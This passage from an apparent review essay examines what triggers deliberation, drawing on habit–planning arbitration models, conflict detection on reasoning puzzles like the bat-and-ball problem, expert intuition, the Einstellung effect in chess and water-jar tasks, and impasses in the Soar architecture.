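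The researchers' model estimates each system's reliability from its recent prediction errors. For planning, the error is surprise about where an action led. For habit, it is the difference between the expected and the actual reward. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* (2024), which applies the same model to obsessive-compulsive disorder, explains that the habit system's uncertainty depends on the size of its errors, whether they are positive or negative. A simple rule of this type is

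$$\chi\leftarrow\chi+\eta\,(|\delta|-\chi),$$

where $\chi$ is the uncertainty, $\delta$ is the latest error in predicting reward and $\eta$ sets how quickly old errors fade. Control shifts towards the system with the better recent record.

Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator* reports as its main result that two regions at the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, seem to weigh the reliability of habit against that of planning and allocate control between them. Brain imaging of this kind shows that activity varies with the quantities in a model, but doesn't show that the regions cause the switch. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) later found that people plan more as a task becomes more complex, but return to model-free (habitual) control when complexity and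 uncertainty are both high.

A rule that compares only the reliability of habit and planning doesn't account for the stakes. Multiplying every reward by five makes neither system more accurate, so the rule predicts no change in how much people plan. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, found that people planned more when planning was the more accurate method, especially when the stakes were high. When planning and habit did equally well, higher stakes made no difference. This second result rules out the simpler explanation that people just try harder for more money.

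Higher stakes do not make everyone plan more. In *Impaired arbitration between reward-related decision-making strategies in Alcohol Users* (2025), people who did not drink alcohol planned more when stakes were high but drinkers did not, although both groups earned about the same. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) treats uncertainty and effort as parts of a single cost-benefit calculation, much like the expected value of control.

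### Can practice alone make a human habit?

Researchers have had trouble showing that enough training makes people insensitive to devaluation, as the rat experiments suggest it should. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (2023) calls habits in the animal researchers' sense "notoriously hard to induce and test in humans", citing work by de Wit and colleagues.

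A more successful method, described in the same paper, puts people under time pressure. Hardwick and colleagues taught people to press one of four keys for each of four pictures. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and another for about 40 trials. Everyone then learned a new version in which two of the pictures had swapped keys. When they had to respond very quickly, the group with more practice pressed the old key more often than the other group. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ.

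Long practice had therefore created a habit, but a little extra time was enough to override it. This fits a race between a fast response and a slow one better than it fits a rule that gives control to the more certain system, since under that rule a well-practised habit should keep control however long the person has. But this isn't a clean test of the rule, because the participants had already experienced the change by practising the new keys, unlike a rat that has never pressed the lever for spoiled food.

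A habit's influence can vary even under time pressure. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) gave people 600 milliseconds to respond and compared their responses when a practised sequence of actions helped and when it got in the way. According to its models, at least half of the participants adjusted the habit's influence to suit the case.

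### A change that has not yet caused an error

All of these models estimate uncertainty from past experience. When the street becomes one-way overnight, the habit system's uncertainty about the driver's usual turn is therefore unchanged, and it can rise only after the turn has gone badly.

Planning would help her only if her mental map were more up to date than her habit. If she has not noticed the sign, her map still shows a two-way street, and planning would send her the same way. If she read about the change in the local paper last week, planning would give the right answer, but she may still turn left because nothing prompts her to plan. The overtrained rat is in this second situation, since it has already learned that the pellets make it ill. Daw and colleagues note that stored values don't reflect even a known change until the animal has taken the action again and experienced the new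 result.

The models allow for some change by giving less weight to old experience, which keeps the habit's variance above zero. Giving old experience even less weight would make misses rarer. In the table, if the habit's variance after long training were above 0.01 instead of 0.005, and the planner's variance were unchanged, planning would regain control after devaluation. But planning would also be in control on every ordinary day, and the animal would lose the benefit of having a habit.

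Even after errors begin, control can take several trials to shift from habit to planning. Suppose the habit's uncertainty under the rule above is 0.05, the planner's is 0.4 and $\eta$ is 0.2. If each trial after the change produces an error of 1, the habit's uncertainty rises to 0.24, then 0.39, then 0.51, so planning takes over only after the third error. Keramati and colleagues found a similar delay when they simulated a task whose rewards reversed without warning. The delay is tolerable when a rat misses a few food pellets, but it could be dangerous when a driver keeps turning the wrong way onto a one-way street.

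A change can also make planning look unreliable, because the planner makes prediction errors too when actions start leading to unexpected places. Daw and colleagues predicted that unexpected changes in a task would favour planning, because planning makes better use of scarce data. In *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol* (2022), people instead planned less in blocks where the links between actions and their results kept changing, at both low and high stakes. Those changes affected the map that planning relies on, so planning less may well have been sensible. The result also means that an unfamiliar situation can push people back towards habit.

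Unlike the rats, people can be told about a change. A passenger who says "that's one-way now" can get the driver to stop and think before she makes an error. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no way for such news to affect the choice between habit and planning.

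## Feelings of rightness and the detection of conflict in reasoning

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Most people think of 10 cents, and according to *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* (2018), the vast majority of university students give that answer. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) explain that if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

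Nearly all of these students could do the sum, so they lack only a reason to check their answer. Nobody tells them they are wrong. Unlike the models of habit and planning, they also have no record of past errors to go by, because most people see the puzzle only once. Any prompt to think again has to come from the answer as it occurs to them. Psychologists have studied two such signals: how right the answer feels, and whether another answer competes with it.

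### How right the first answer feels

Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook introduced the *two-response method* in 2011. A person reads a problem, gives the first answer that comes to mind and rates how right it feels. She then sees the problem again and takes as long as she likes to give a final answer. The rating measures her *feeling of rightness*, which Ackerman and Thompson (2017) distinguish from final confidence, her estimate of the chance that her final answer is correct.

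Thompson and her colleagues measured deliberation by how long people spent on the second look and whether they changed their answers. In all four kinds of reasoning problem they tried, a weaker feeling of rightness went with longer rethinking and more changed answers, as we would expect if people deliberate when the feeling falls below some threshold. But they measured the feeling without manipulating it, so the difficulty of a problem might have independently weakened the feeling and lengthened the thinking.

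The feeling depends heavily on how quickly an answer comes to mind. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013), the speed of people's first answers reliably predicted how right those answers felt, for both "if–then" arguments and probability problems. "10 cents" comes quickly because $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and ten cents. As *Feelings of error in reasoning* (2014) points out, an answer that comes this easily can create a strong intuition that it is correct and needs no further analysis.

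Familiarity can have the same effect even when the person has no stored answer. In 1992, Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter showed people arithmetic problems, some of them many times, and gave them less than a second to decide whether to recall the answer or work it out. People who had often seen a pair of numbers tended to choose recall, even when the problem now called for a different operation. They relied on the familiar numbers to choose between a default response and deliberation.

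The feeling of rightness is somewhat informative about accuracy. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* (2023) reports four studies with puzzles like the bat and ball, in which people were more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. The gap was smaller than on similar but easier problems without a tempting wrong answer. Average confidence in the tempting wrong answers was above the midpoint of the scale, and in two of the studies it was as high as confidence in correct answers to the easier problems. In those two studies, a confidence threshold for triggering deliberation that was low enough to spare the correct answers would also have missed most of the mistakes.

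### Doubt behind wrong answers

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviews evidence for the second signal, a competing answer. In one of his examples, drawing a red marble from one of two trays wins a prize. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The small tray gives a 10% chance of winning and the large tray 9%, but people often choose the large one because it has more red marbles. A matched problem puts 11 red marbles in the large tray, so that it has both more red marbles and a higher proportion of them. Researchers call the first version a *conflict problem* and the second a *no-conflict problem*.

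In most studies of this type, people who give the wrong answer take longer over the conflict problem and are less confident in their answer than on the other version, although someone who thinks only about the number of red marbles should treat nine and eleven alike. *Biased but in Doubt* (2011) describes a brain-imaging study in which the anterior cingulate cortex, the region that Botvinick and colleagues connected with conflict, was also more active on conflict problems. The increase was as clear in people who answered wrongly as in those who answered correctly.

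In 2013, De Neys, Rossi and Houdé measured the drop in confidence on the bat-and-ball problem. People who answered "10 cents" were about ten percentage points less confident than they were on a control problem, but still more than 80% confident. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* questions whether this counts as noticing an error, since a person can be slightly less sure of one answer than of another and still think both are right.

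Average confidence can also be lower on the conflict version when some people notice no conflict and others are more confident on that version. The share of people who detect no conflict is hard to estimate. If a person's confidence varied at random, it would be lower on the conflict problem about half the time, and a researcher who treated every drop as detection would then count that person as having noticed the conflict.

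Some studies found no conflict detection at all. *Seeing the conflict* (Frey, Bago and De Neys, 2017) discusses one by Mata and colleagues, who recorded people's eye movements on variants of the bat-and-ball problem. Mata's group thinks that errors can arise when a person takes in the problem or when she works on it. Someone who misreads the problem as saying "the bat costs 1 dollar" has no conflict to detect, because her answer is correct for the problem she read.

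Another difficulty is that people might be faster and surer on some control problems just because those problems are easier. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* (2016) pairs a conflict problem about a postcard and a pen with a control in which a magazine and a banana cost 290 cents together and the magazine costs 200 cents. The control leaves out "more than" and needs only one subtraction. But biased reasoners were also slower and less confident on the conflict versions of problems whose two versions differ only in their numbers, where this explanation doesn't work. *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* (2023) describes one such pair, in which a group consists of 995 people from one profession and 5 from another, and the control swaps the two numbers.

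### Right answers at the first attempt

If people feel some doubt when they give wrong answers, the correct answer may already be influencing them before they deliberate. Older theories ruled this out. As Mata, Ferreira and Sherman summarise them, the intuitive answer always comes first and slow reasoning may then correct it.

Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this with a stricter two-response method. People had to give their first answer within a few seconds while holding a pattern of dots in memory, which left them little capacity to deliberate. Afterwards they could reconsider freely. Many of those who ended with the correct answer had already given it at the first stage.

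This finding is about people who end up right, who are a minority on the bat-and-ball problem. As a made-up example, suppose 20 out of 100 people finish with the correct answer, "5 cents". If 13 of them said so at once and 7 corrected themselves, most of the correct answers were intuitive, but 80 people were still wrong after unlimited time.

De Neys cites a larger study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll that is consistent with this. Across many classic reasoning problems, limiting deliberation lowered accuracy from about 62% to 52%, so people reached most of the correct answers without much deliberation.

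People might still have deliberated briefly under these limits. De Neys concedes that no experiment can rule this out, because there is no agreed cut-off between intuition and deliberation, but he points out that shorter deadlines and heavier memory loads typically left the results unchanged. People also often struggled to justify their fast correct answers, though they could usually explain the same answers after they had time to think.

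### How two intuitions could start deliberation

De Neys uses these findings to propose a new account of what triggers slow reasoning. He first argues that the older proposals fail. If slow reasoning checks the fast answer against its own, it must already be running to have an answer, so the conflict can't be what starts it. A light form of slow reasoning doesn't help, because either it can find the right answer, which makes hard thinking unnecessary, or it can't, which leaves it nothing to compare with the fast answer. Adding a third system to compare the answers doesn't help either, since slow reasoning would still have to produce its answer first. Running both kinds of reasoning all the time avoids the problem but wastes effort whenever the fast answer is good enough.

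He concludes that the trigger has to be a fast process and that the competing answer has to be available to it without deliberation. In his model, a problem brings to mind one or more *intuitions*, which are fast and mostly learned responses of different strengths. The strength of each can rise and fall over time, and it depends on how thoroughly the person has practised the response. The signal is *uncertainty*, which is high when the two intuitions are about equally strong:

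$$U=1-|I_1-I_2|.$$

Here $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the strengths of the intuitions, each between 0 and 1. Deliberation begins when $U$ reaches a threshold. The following made-up figures apply the rule to the bat and ball with a threshold of 0.7:

| Person | "10 cents" | "5 cents" | Uncertainty | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no second intuition | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | Answers "10 cents" |
| Has a weak second intuition | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Answers "10 cents" with some doubt |
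| Has two close intuitions | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Deliberates |
| Has practised such problems | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Answers "5 cents" |
| Has no intuition at all | 0 | 0 | 1 | Deliberates |

The second row gives De Neys's explanation of why some people sense that something is off and still give the wrong answer. The fourth row covers people who answer correctly on the first attempt.

Deliberation changes the strengths of the intuitions, and it stops when uncertainty falls back below the threshold. Suppose the person in the third row adds up the prices, gets 1.20 and lowers "10 cents" from 0.8 to 0.2. Uncertainty falls to 0.6, so she stops and answers "5 cents". If she instead finds an argument for "10 cents" and raises it to 0.95, uncertainty falls to 0.65 and she stops with the wrong answer. If she looks for an argument for "10 cents" and finds none, its strength may drop towards 0.6, making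 her more uncertain than before and prolonging deliberation.

De Neys presents the formula as a first attempt. He notes that two intuitions of strength 0.1 produce the same uncertainty as two of strength 0.9, although a conflict between two weak intuitions hardly seems worth deliberating about. One remedy he suggests is to multiply $U$ by both strengths, which gives 0.01 for the weak pair and 0.81 for the strong one. But with no intuition at all, the product is 0 instead of 1, so a completely unfamiliar problem would no longer trigger deliberation. (The neural measure of conflict has the same property.) A working version of the formula would need a separate rule for problems that bring nothing to mind.

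### Does doubt lead to better thinking?

In one of the 34 commentaries printed with De Neys's article, Rakefet Ackerman and Kinga Morsanyi complain of a "mysterious 'deliberation threshold'" and list other influences on how long people think, including instructions, time pressure, ability and anxiety. They also point to research on when people stop thinking. In Ackerman's model, people settle for less and less confidence as time passes, so they may give up while still unsure. De Neys agrees that his model needs these additions.

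He is less willing to treat the feeling of rightness as the basic signal. He argues that if an answer feels less right on a conflict problem, something must have caused that, and a competing intuition would explain it. It is fair to ask for a cause, but competition isn't the only possible one. In his own model, a single weak intuition also produces uncertainty, and weak intuitions may come more slowly.

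The link from uncertainty to deliberation is also less well established than the link from conflict to doubt. In the model, uncertainty can rise without reaching the threshold, so people may notice a conflict and think no further. This makes the model hard to refute unless researchers can measure the threshold independently of whether people deliberate. Slower answers don't show that people deliberated, because competition alone can slow a response. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* interprets its results as a possible sign of fast conflict detection without slow reasoning.

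In another commentary, Lee and Morewedge cite their work on anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on people's estimates. Greater uncertainty did not make answers more accurate, as they would expect more deliberation to do. De Neys replies that people may have deliberated to rationalise their first answer, and that response times would be a better test.

*Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* lists justification as one of four functions of deliberation, along with controlling responses, generating new ones and regulation. The two-response studies suggest that correction is uncommon, since people seldom moved from a wrong first answer to a right final one. But they don't show that everyone else was justifying a first answer, because some people try to solve the problem and fail. Edward Stupple and Linden Ball describe a puzzle about a patch of lily pads that doubles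 in size every day. People are told which day it covers the whole lake and have to say when it covered half. Those who gave an unusual wrong answer took longer on average than those who gave the right answer or the tempting wrong one, so their trigger for deliberation may have worked even though they got the puzzle wrong.

### Logic or surface cues

Even a reliable drop in confidence doesn't show what the competing intuition is. Feiman (2023) objects in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence* that measuring how one process interferes with another shows little about how either works alone. A person who hesitates over the large tray may have a rough sense of proportion or may be reacting to some other feature of the numbers.

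*Logical intuitions or matching heuristics* (2025) summarises evidence that had seemed to support a genuine intuition for logic. An argument's validity affects how likeable, believable or bright people judge it to be, even though they aren't asked about logic. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, reply that the effect on liking disappears when researchers control for surface features, such as words that recur in the premises and the conclusion.

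They use two arguments to show how this could mislead studies of conflict detection. The first argument is that all flowers need water and roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, as the second argument shows by replacing roses with humans. Experimenters usually label the roses argument a conflict problem, because its conclusion is believable but doesn't follow logically, and the humans argument a no-conflict problem, because its conclusion is neither believable nor logically valid.

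But many people find this form of argument convincing, and about 60–70% accept it when the content is abstract. If a person goes by matching words, both arguments feel valid to her. The roses argument, which the experimenters label as a conflict problem, then creates no conflict for her because its conclusion is true. The humans argument, which they label as a no-conflict problem, does create one because its conclusion is absurd.

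Earlier data fit this account. Kosourikhina and Handley cite a study by Brisson and colleagues in which valid arguments generally showed the usual effect, but invalid arguments mostly showed the reverse, with people faster or more confident on the supposed conflict problems. Kosourikhina and Handley summarize their own conclusion in their subtitle, "All heuristics, no logic".

This does not refute De Neys's trigger, which can work with any two intuitions. But he expects these intuitions to overlap with the real principles, because people acquired them by practising those principles. If the second intuition is a surface cue, it will signal errors only when the cue matches the right answer. The trigger would then miss the error in the roses argument, and a person would accept the argument without any doubt.

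### What has to be learned beforehand

Keith Stanovich made a related point in 2018 about what he calls *mindware*, the learned rules and knowledge a person can use in reasoning. Someone who has never learned how proportions work cannot detect that her choice of tray violates the rule. Her mistake may look the same as that of someone who knows the rule but didn't bother to apply it, but telling her to think harder would not help.

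With enough practice, the rule can become an intuition. Stanovich and Maggie Toplak, in their commentary on De Neys, mention statistics teachers who can't remember when the basic rules of probability weren't obvious to them. They say researchers had accepted this kind of learning long before 2023. De Neys disputes the dates but agrees that such learning happens. He also admits there is little direct evidence that the intuitions he describes arise this way, though a few training studies look promising.

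Deliberation can also start without a second intuition. A problem may be so new that it brings to mind no answer, or only one weak one. Feedback may also contradict an expectation, as when someone who expects a new colleague called Sue to be a woman hears that Sue is a man. Neither trigger works when a familiar-looking problem brings a strong wrong answer to mind and offers no feedback. De Neys's detector then depends on a second intuition that the person has already learned well enough to compete with the first. But a change in circumstances can make the first answer wrong before anyone has had the chance to practise the second.

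## When experts can trust intuition and when they miss a change

Experts have practised many more responses than other people, so they are more likely to know an alternative when the usual one stops working. But they have also relied on the usual one far more often. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuition. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuition works well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) compared their views, expecting to disagree, and found that they agreed on most points.

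### Stable cues and enough practice

Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as simply recognition. A cue in the situation brings back a memory that contains the answer. For this to work, the environment must have *high validity*, meaning stable relationships between cues a person could identify and what happens next. The person must also have had enough practice, with quick, clear feedback, to learn these relationships.

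Fire commanders largely meet both conditions. A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and a commander with years of experience has seen many fires develop. Nurses in newborn intensive care units do too. In one study, some of them could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though they couldn't at first explain how. Researchers identified the cues by asking the nurses about particular cases. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

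Long-range political forecasters don't meet the conditions for trusting intuition. Philip Tetlock tracked experts' predictions for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment, because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. More practice wouldn't help if there are no stable patterns to learn, and the feedback is also late and ambiguous.

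An environment can have high validity even when outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player still loses many hands, but her skill reliably improves her bets. Feedback can also be quick, clear and misleading. An early 20th-century physician had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and tested these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches kept coming true.

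People can feel confident in an intuition whether or not the conditions hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Like the feeling of rightness, confidence has sources other than accuracy. It often depends on how well the available information fits together, so people can become very confident from flimsy, redundant evidence. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend judging an intuition by the environment and by the person's history of learning that environment. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise develops only under particular conditions.

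These conditions concern how someone acquired an intuition, but the situation may have changed since then. The driver learned her usual turn with stable cues and prompt feedback, before the street became one-way. Kahneman and Klein give a similar example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose supports have unexpected damage to their heat shielding. They correctly count this as a lack of opportunity to learn, but the firefighters would need to know about the damage to realise that their experience didn't apply.

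### One option, tested in imagination

Commanders check the action that recognition suggests before they take it. In a 1986 study, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco expected commanders to choose between two options, because the commanders had no time to compare more. Usually the commanders thought of only one. They recognised the type of fire, which suggested an action, and then imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If it would, they went ahead. If they foresaw a problem, they modified the action, and if they couldn't do that easily, they moved on to the next most plausible one. Klein calls this *recognition-primed decision making*.

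In a made-up example, a commander considers sending a crew through the back door to reach a kitchen fire. He imagines them going in and realises they would have to pass under a sagging ceiling. He changes the plan to have them enter through a side window, imagines them doing so, and gives the order. He never compares this plan with fighting the fire from outside.

Imagining the outcome is the deliberate part of the process, and in this model the commander does it routinely, whether or not he feels doubt. It can be quick because he examines only one action at a time. But he checks only whether that action would work, not whether another would work better. He also relies on the same experience that suggested the action. In the damaged skyscraper, a commander who didn't know about the damage would imagine the floors holding for as long as they usually do and approve a plan that endangered his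 crew.

Klein's method makes it hard to say how often such errors happen. Researchers in his tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and their record of success, and take the best practitioners as the standard. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition use a more demanding standard, the best decision anyone could have made from the same information. A commander could do well by Klein's standard and still regularly overlook a better option that his colleagues also overlook.

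### A familiar method hides a shorter one

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins studied people overlooking better options in a much simpler task. He asked them to measure out amounts of water using three jars, A, B and C. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling B and pouring off enough to fill A once and C twice:

$$B-A-2C = 127-21-6 = 100.$$

After several problems of this kind, people used the method by default. Luchins then gave them problems where a shorter method also worked, and finally one that only a shorter method could solve.

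| Jars A, B and C | Amount wanted | Result of B − A − 2C | Result of A − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80% of people trained to use a long method missed a shorter one when both worked. On the problem that the long method couldn't solve, 64% of them failed, compared with 5% of a group that had skipped the training problems. Psychologists call this reliance on a learned method the *Einstellung effect*, from a German word for a mental set.

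Missing the shorter method did little harm, since the long one still gave the right amount and only took some extra pouring. The 64% failure rate is more troubling. Failure is usually one of the more reliable signals for deliberation, and here it was obvious, because the old method gave 42 instead of 25. Many people concluded that the problem had no solution, so they could tell that their default had failed. A failure to trigger deliberation therefore doesn't explain their result. They had reason to look for another method but apparently couldn't think of one.

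More practice strengthens the Einstellung effect. Crooks and McNeil varied the number of training problems from none to 40 and found that people became steadily less flexible as the number rose. A warning can weaken the effect: according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), when Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half of them found a shorter method. Such a warning is an easy way to trigger deliberation from outside, but Luchins already knew that a shorter method existed.

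### Chess players who thought they were looking elsewhere

Bilalić and colleagues tested chess players on chess, because solving a few water-jar problems doesn't make anyone an expert. They showed the players a position with two ways to force checkmate. The *smothered mate*, a famous sequence that good players learn early, took five moves, and a less familiar sequence took three. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Those who missed it then saw the same position with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this altered position.

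Chess ratings provide a measure of the effect's size. The scale has an average of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200 points.

| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the short mate with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
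| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | Not tested | 0% |

Every expert who missed the short mate found it once the familiar one was gone, so they all had the skill to find it. With the familiar mate present, they did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did without it, a gap so large that the weaker player would almost never win a game between them.

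The estimate is rough because each group had only 6 to 11 players. Candidate masters and Class C players also both scored zero, which would hide any difference between them. But a second experiment, with four more typical positions, gave a similar result without any zeros. Candidate masters found the best move 35% of the time when a familiar good move was present, and Class C players found it 47% of the time when there was no such move.

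In the smothered-mate position, all the players noticed the familiar mate first and then looked for a shorter one. So they had begun to deliberate, partly because the instructions called for it. Those who failed to find the shorter mate typically searched for eight or nine seconds, about as long as the seven to ten seconds the successful players needed.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded expert players' eye movements to find out where they had been searching. The players said they were looking for a better solution, but they kept looking at the squares involved in the one they had already found. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in a magazine article with the same title, describe how surprised the five players were to hear that the short mate had been there all along; one insisted that it must have been a different problem.

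Their explanation is that the first familiar pattern directs a person's attention to whatever fits it. What she then sees confirms the pattern and keeps her attention there. If Kahneman and Klein are right about where confidence comes from, this search could also make her more confident, even though she has hardly looked at any alternative.

Five players are a small sample, but Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found the same pattern in 34 players. Those who chose a familiar but inferior move kept looking at its part of the board to the end, while experts who found the best move gradually looked away from that area. Gaze is only an indirect measure of thought, however.

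The familiar idea can interfere even when it is no longer possible. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that chess experts who had first seen the original position took 78 seconds to find the short mate in the altered one, compared with 37 seconds for equally strong players who saw only the altered position.

### How greater skill helps

All six grandmasters found the short mate and none of the eleven candidate masters did, so greater expertise reduced the effect. But the perfect score may overstate how well grandmasters resist it. A curve that Bilalić and colleagues fitted to the results predicts only a 64% chance of finding the mate for a player rated 2550, about the grandmasters' average, and a 1% chance for a player rated 2150.

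In the second experiment, some of the strongest players saw the best move at once and never had to get past the familiar one. The strongest players who missed it at first were still more likely than weaker players to find it later. In three of the four positions, grandmasters and international masters found it later in 11 of 12 such cases, masters in 13 of 24 and candidate masters in 11 of 32.

Bilalić and colleagues think the strongest players have seen the rarer pattern often enough for it to come to mind within a few seconds. This is close to De Neys's view of reasoning, in which a person doubts her first answer only if she has already learned a competing one. It also explains why chess experience can make people more flexible even though practice with the water jars made them less so. Solving forty problems the same way strengthens one response, while years of varied chess strengthen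 many, including some that are rarely useful.

An earlier experiment by Pertti Saariluoma suggests how specific this learning can be. He gave 12 chess players a position that had two short solutions as well as a smothered mate, and 10 of them missed both short solutions. Half the players then practised problems with one of the short solutions, and half practised the other. When they saw the original position again, each group found the solution it had practised and overlooked the other.

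Experts also underestimate how much a familiar solution can keep people from finding a better one. Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates to 12 other experts, who guessed that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one. Only 18% of masters and none of the candidate masters did. An expert who relied on guesses like these to decide how often to double-check her first ideas would probably check too seldom.

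### Experts in altered tasks

In the chess studies a better solution existed from the start, but other researchers have changed the task itself. Frensch and Sternberg had bridge players compete against a computer under modified rules. The experts still played better than the novices, but they had more trouble with changes to the game's deep structure, while novices had more trouble with changes to its appearance. Hecht and Proffitt reported that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted glass, but a more carefully controlled replication found the opposite.

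Bilalić and colleagues object that these studies test experts outside their field, since bridge with new rules is a different game and serving drinks isn't practice in judging angles. This is a reasonable objection to calling experts inflexible in general, but it matters less when the question is how experts handle change, because a change often takes them outside their field without their realizing it.

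In *Knowledge partitioning*, Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) asked experts to predict how bushfires would spread, which depends on complex but well-understood physics. The experts were usually accurate but sometimes made large errors, even within their own field. Predictions were difficult when the wind blew downhill, because fire tends to spread both with the wind and up a slope. When the experts thought of the fire as one to bring under control, they mostly expected it to follow the wind. When they thought of an identical fire as a back burn, which crews light to deprive an advancing fire of fuel, they expected it to go uphill against the wind. The experts seem to have learned separate defaults for the two kinds of job, and the description of the job determined which one they used.

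### Which changes experts notice

Kahneman and Klein also describe experts who notice that something is wrong before anyone else does. Klein regards this as a mark of expertise, and gives the example of physicians who sense that a case fits no familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Detecting this novelty takes practice, because a person has to know what ordinary cases look like before an odd one stands out. Kahneman and Klein distinguish this skill from confidence. Experts can be good at detecting when a situation doesn't match the patterns they know, but even they seem to be poor at telling whether their own intuition came from skill or a crude shortcut.

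Some experts also know where their competence ends. Weather forecasters and engineers typically refuse to make judgements outside their area, and Kahneman and Klein link this to clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. By contrast, financial professionals get good feedback on some short-term judgements and may carry the resulting confidence over to long-term judgements, where they have little skill.

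Surgeons need to notice trouble during work that has become largely automatic. In research published in 2010, the surgeon Carol-anne Moulton and her colleagues interviewed surgeons and watched them operate. Surgeons planned some slowdowns in advance, such as for a step they knew to be dangerous, and slowed down at other times because something unexpected came up. Slowing down could mean stopping, or just removing distractions and concentrating harder. The researchers also describe "drifting", in which a surgeon carries on in the routine way when the situation calls for more attention. Interviews are better evidence for how surgeons slow down than for how often they fail to, since a surgeon can't report a warning sign she never noticed. Planned slowing, like a checklist or a time-out, doesn't depend on the surgeon noticing a warning sign.

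Bilalić and McLeod report that radiologists often fix on the first abnormality they find in a chest X-ray and overlook others that they would recognise immediately if they saw them alone. Whether experts notice that they are missing something seems to depend on whether a familiar pattern fits. A physician notices when a patient's symptoms match no known illness because she has no answer, whereas a radiologist who has found one familiar abnormality has an answer and can easily stop looking.

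It also matters whether the familiar response is visibly bad or merely second best. In one of Sheridan and Reingold's chess problems, the familiar move was good but another was better. The familiar move was chosen by 8 of the 17 experts and 8 of the 17 novices, although the experts were better at finding the best move. In three other problems the familiar move was a blunder, and no expert chose it. These results fit the idea that experts test a move by imagining what follows, which would expose a blunder but would not rule out an adequate move. But only one problem had a good familiar move, so something else about that position may have contributed.

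Experience with exceptions helps experts notice a change, but their responses to exceptions can become habits too. In their third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues gave three positions in turn to 12 players who specialised in the same line of play. In the first position, a standard plan was correct. In the second, one bishop stood on a different square, which made the plan bad, and the players also knew this exception. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had also moved, which made the plan good again. Only four players, all grandmasters, found the plan. Most players considered it and rejected it because they had learned to treat the bishop's position as a warning. The grandmasters who succeeded were dissatisfied with the other plans too, so they re-examined the one they had rejected.

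## Impasses and broken expectations in classical AI

In symbolic AI, where programs work with explicit rules and facts, programmers write the trigger for deliberation, so anyone can read what sets it off. Psychologists, by contrast, have to use response times, eye movements and brain scans to infer what makes a person stop and think.

### How Soar gets stuck

Soar is a general design for intelligent agents that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) describes it as a set of fixed building blocks. The programmer adds task knowledge in the form of if–then rules.

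According to the Soar manual, some of these rules propose *operators*, the steps the agent could take next. Others attach *preferences* to the operators, such as "best", "worse than that one" or "prohibited". A fixed procedure then evaluates the preferences. If this yields a single operator, Soar selects it and carries it out. If it doesn't, or if no rule exists to carry out the selected operator, Soar has reached an *impasse* and opens a subgoal to resolve it. Work on this subgoal is deliberation, triggered by the impasse.

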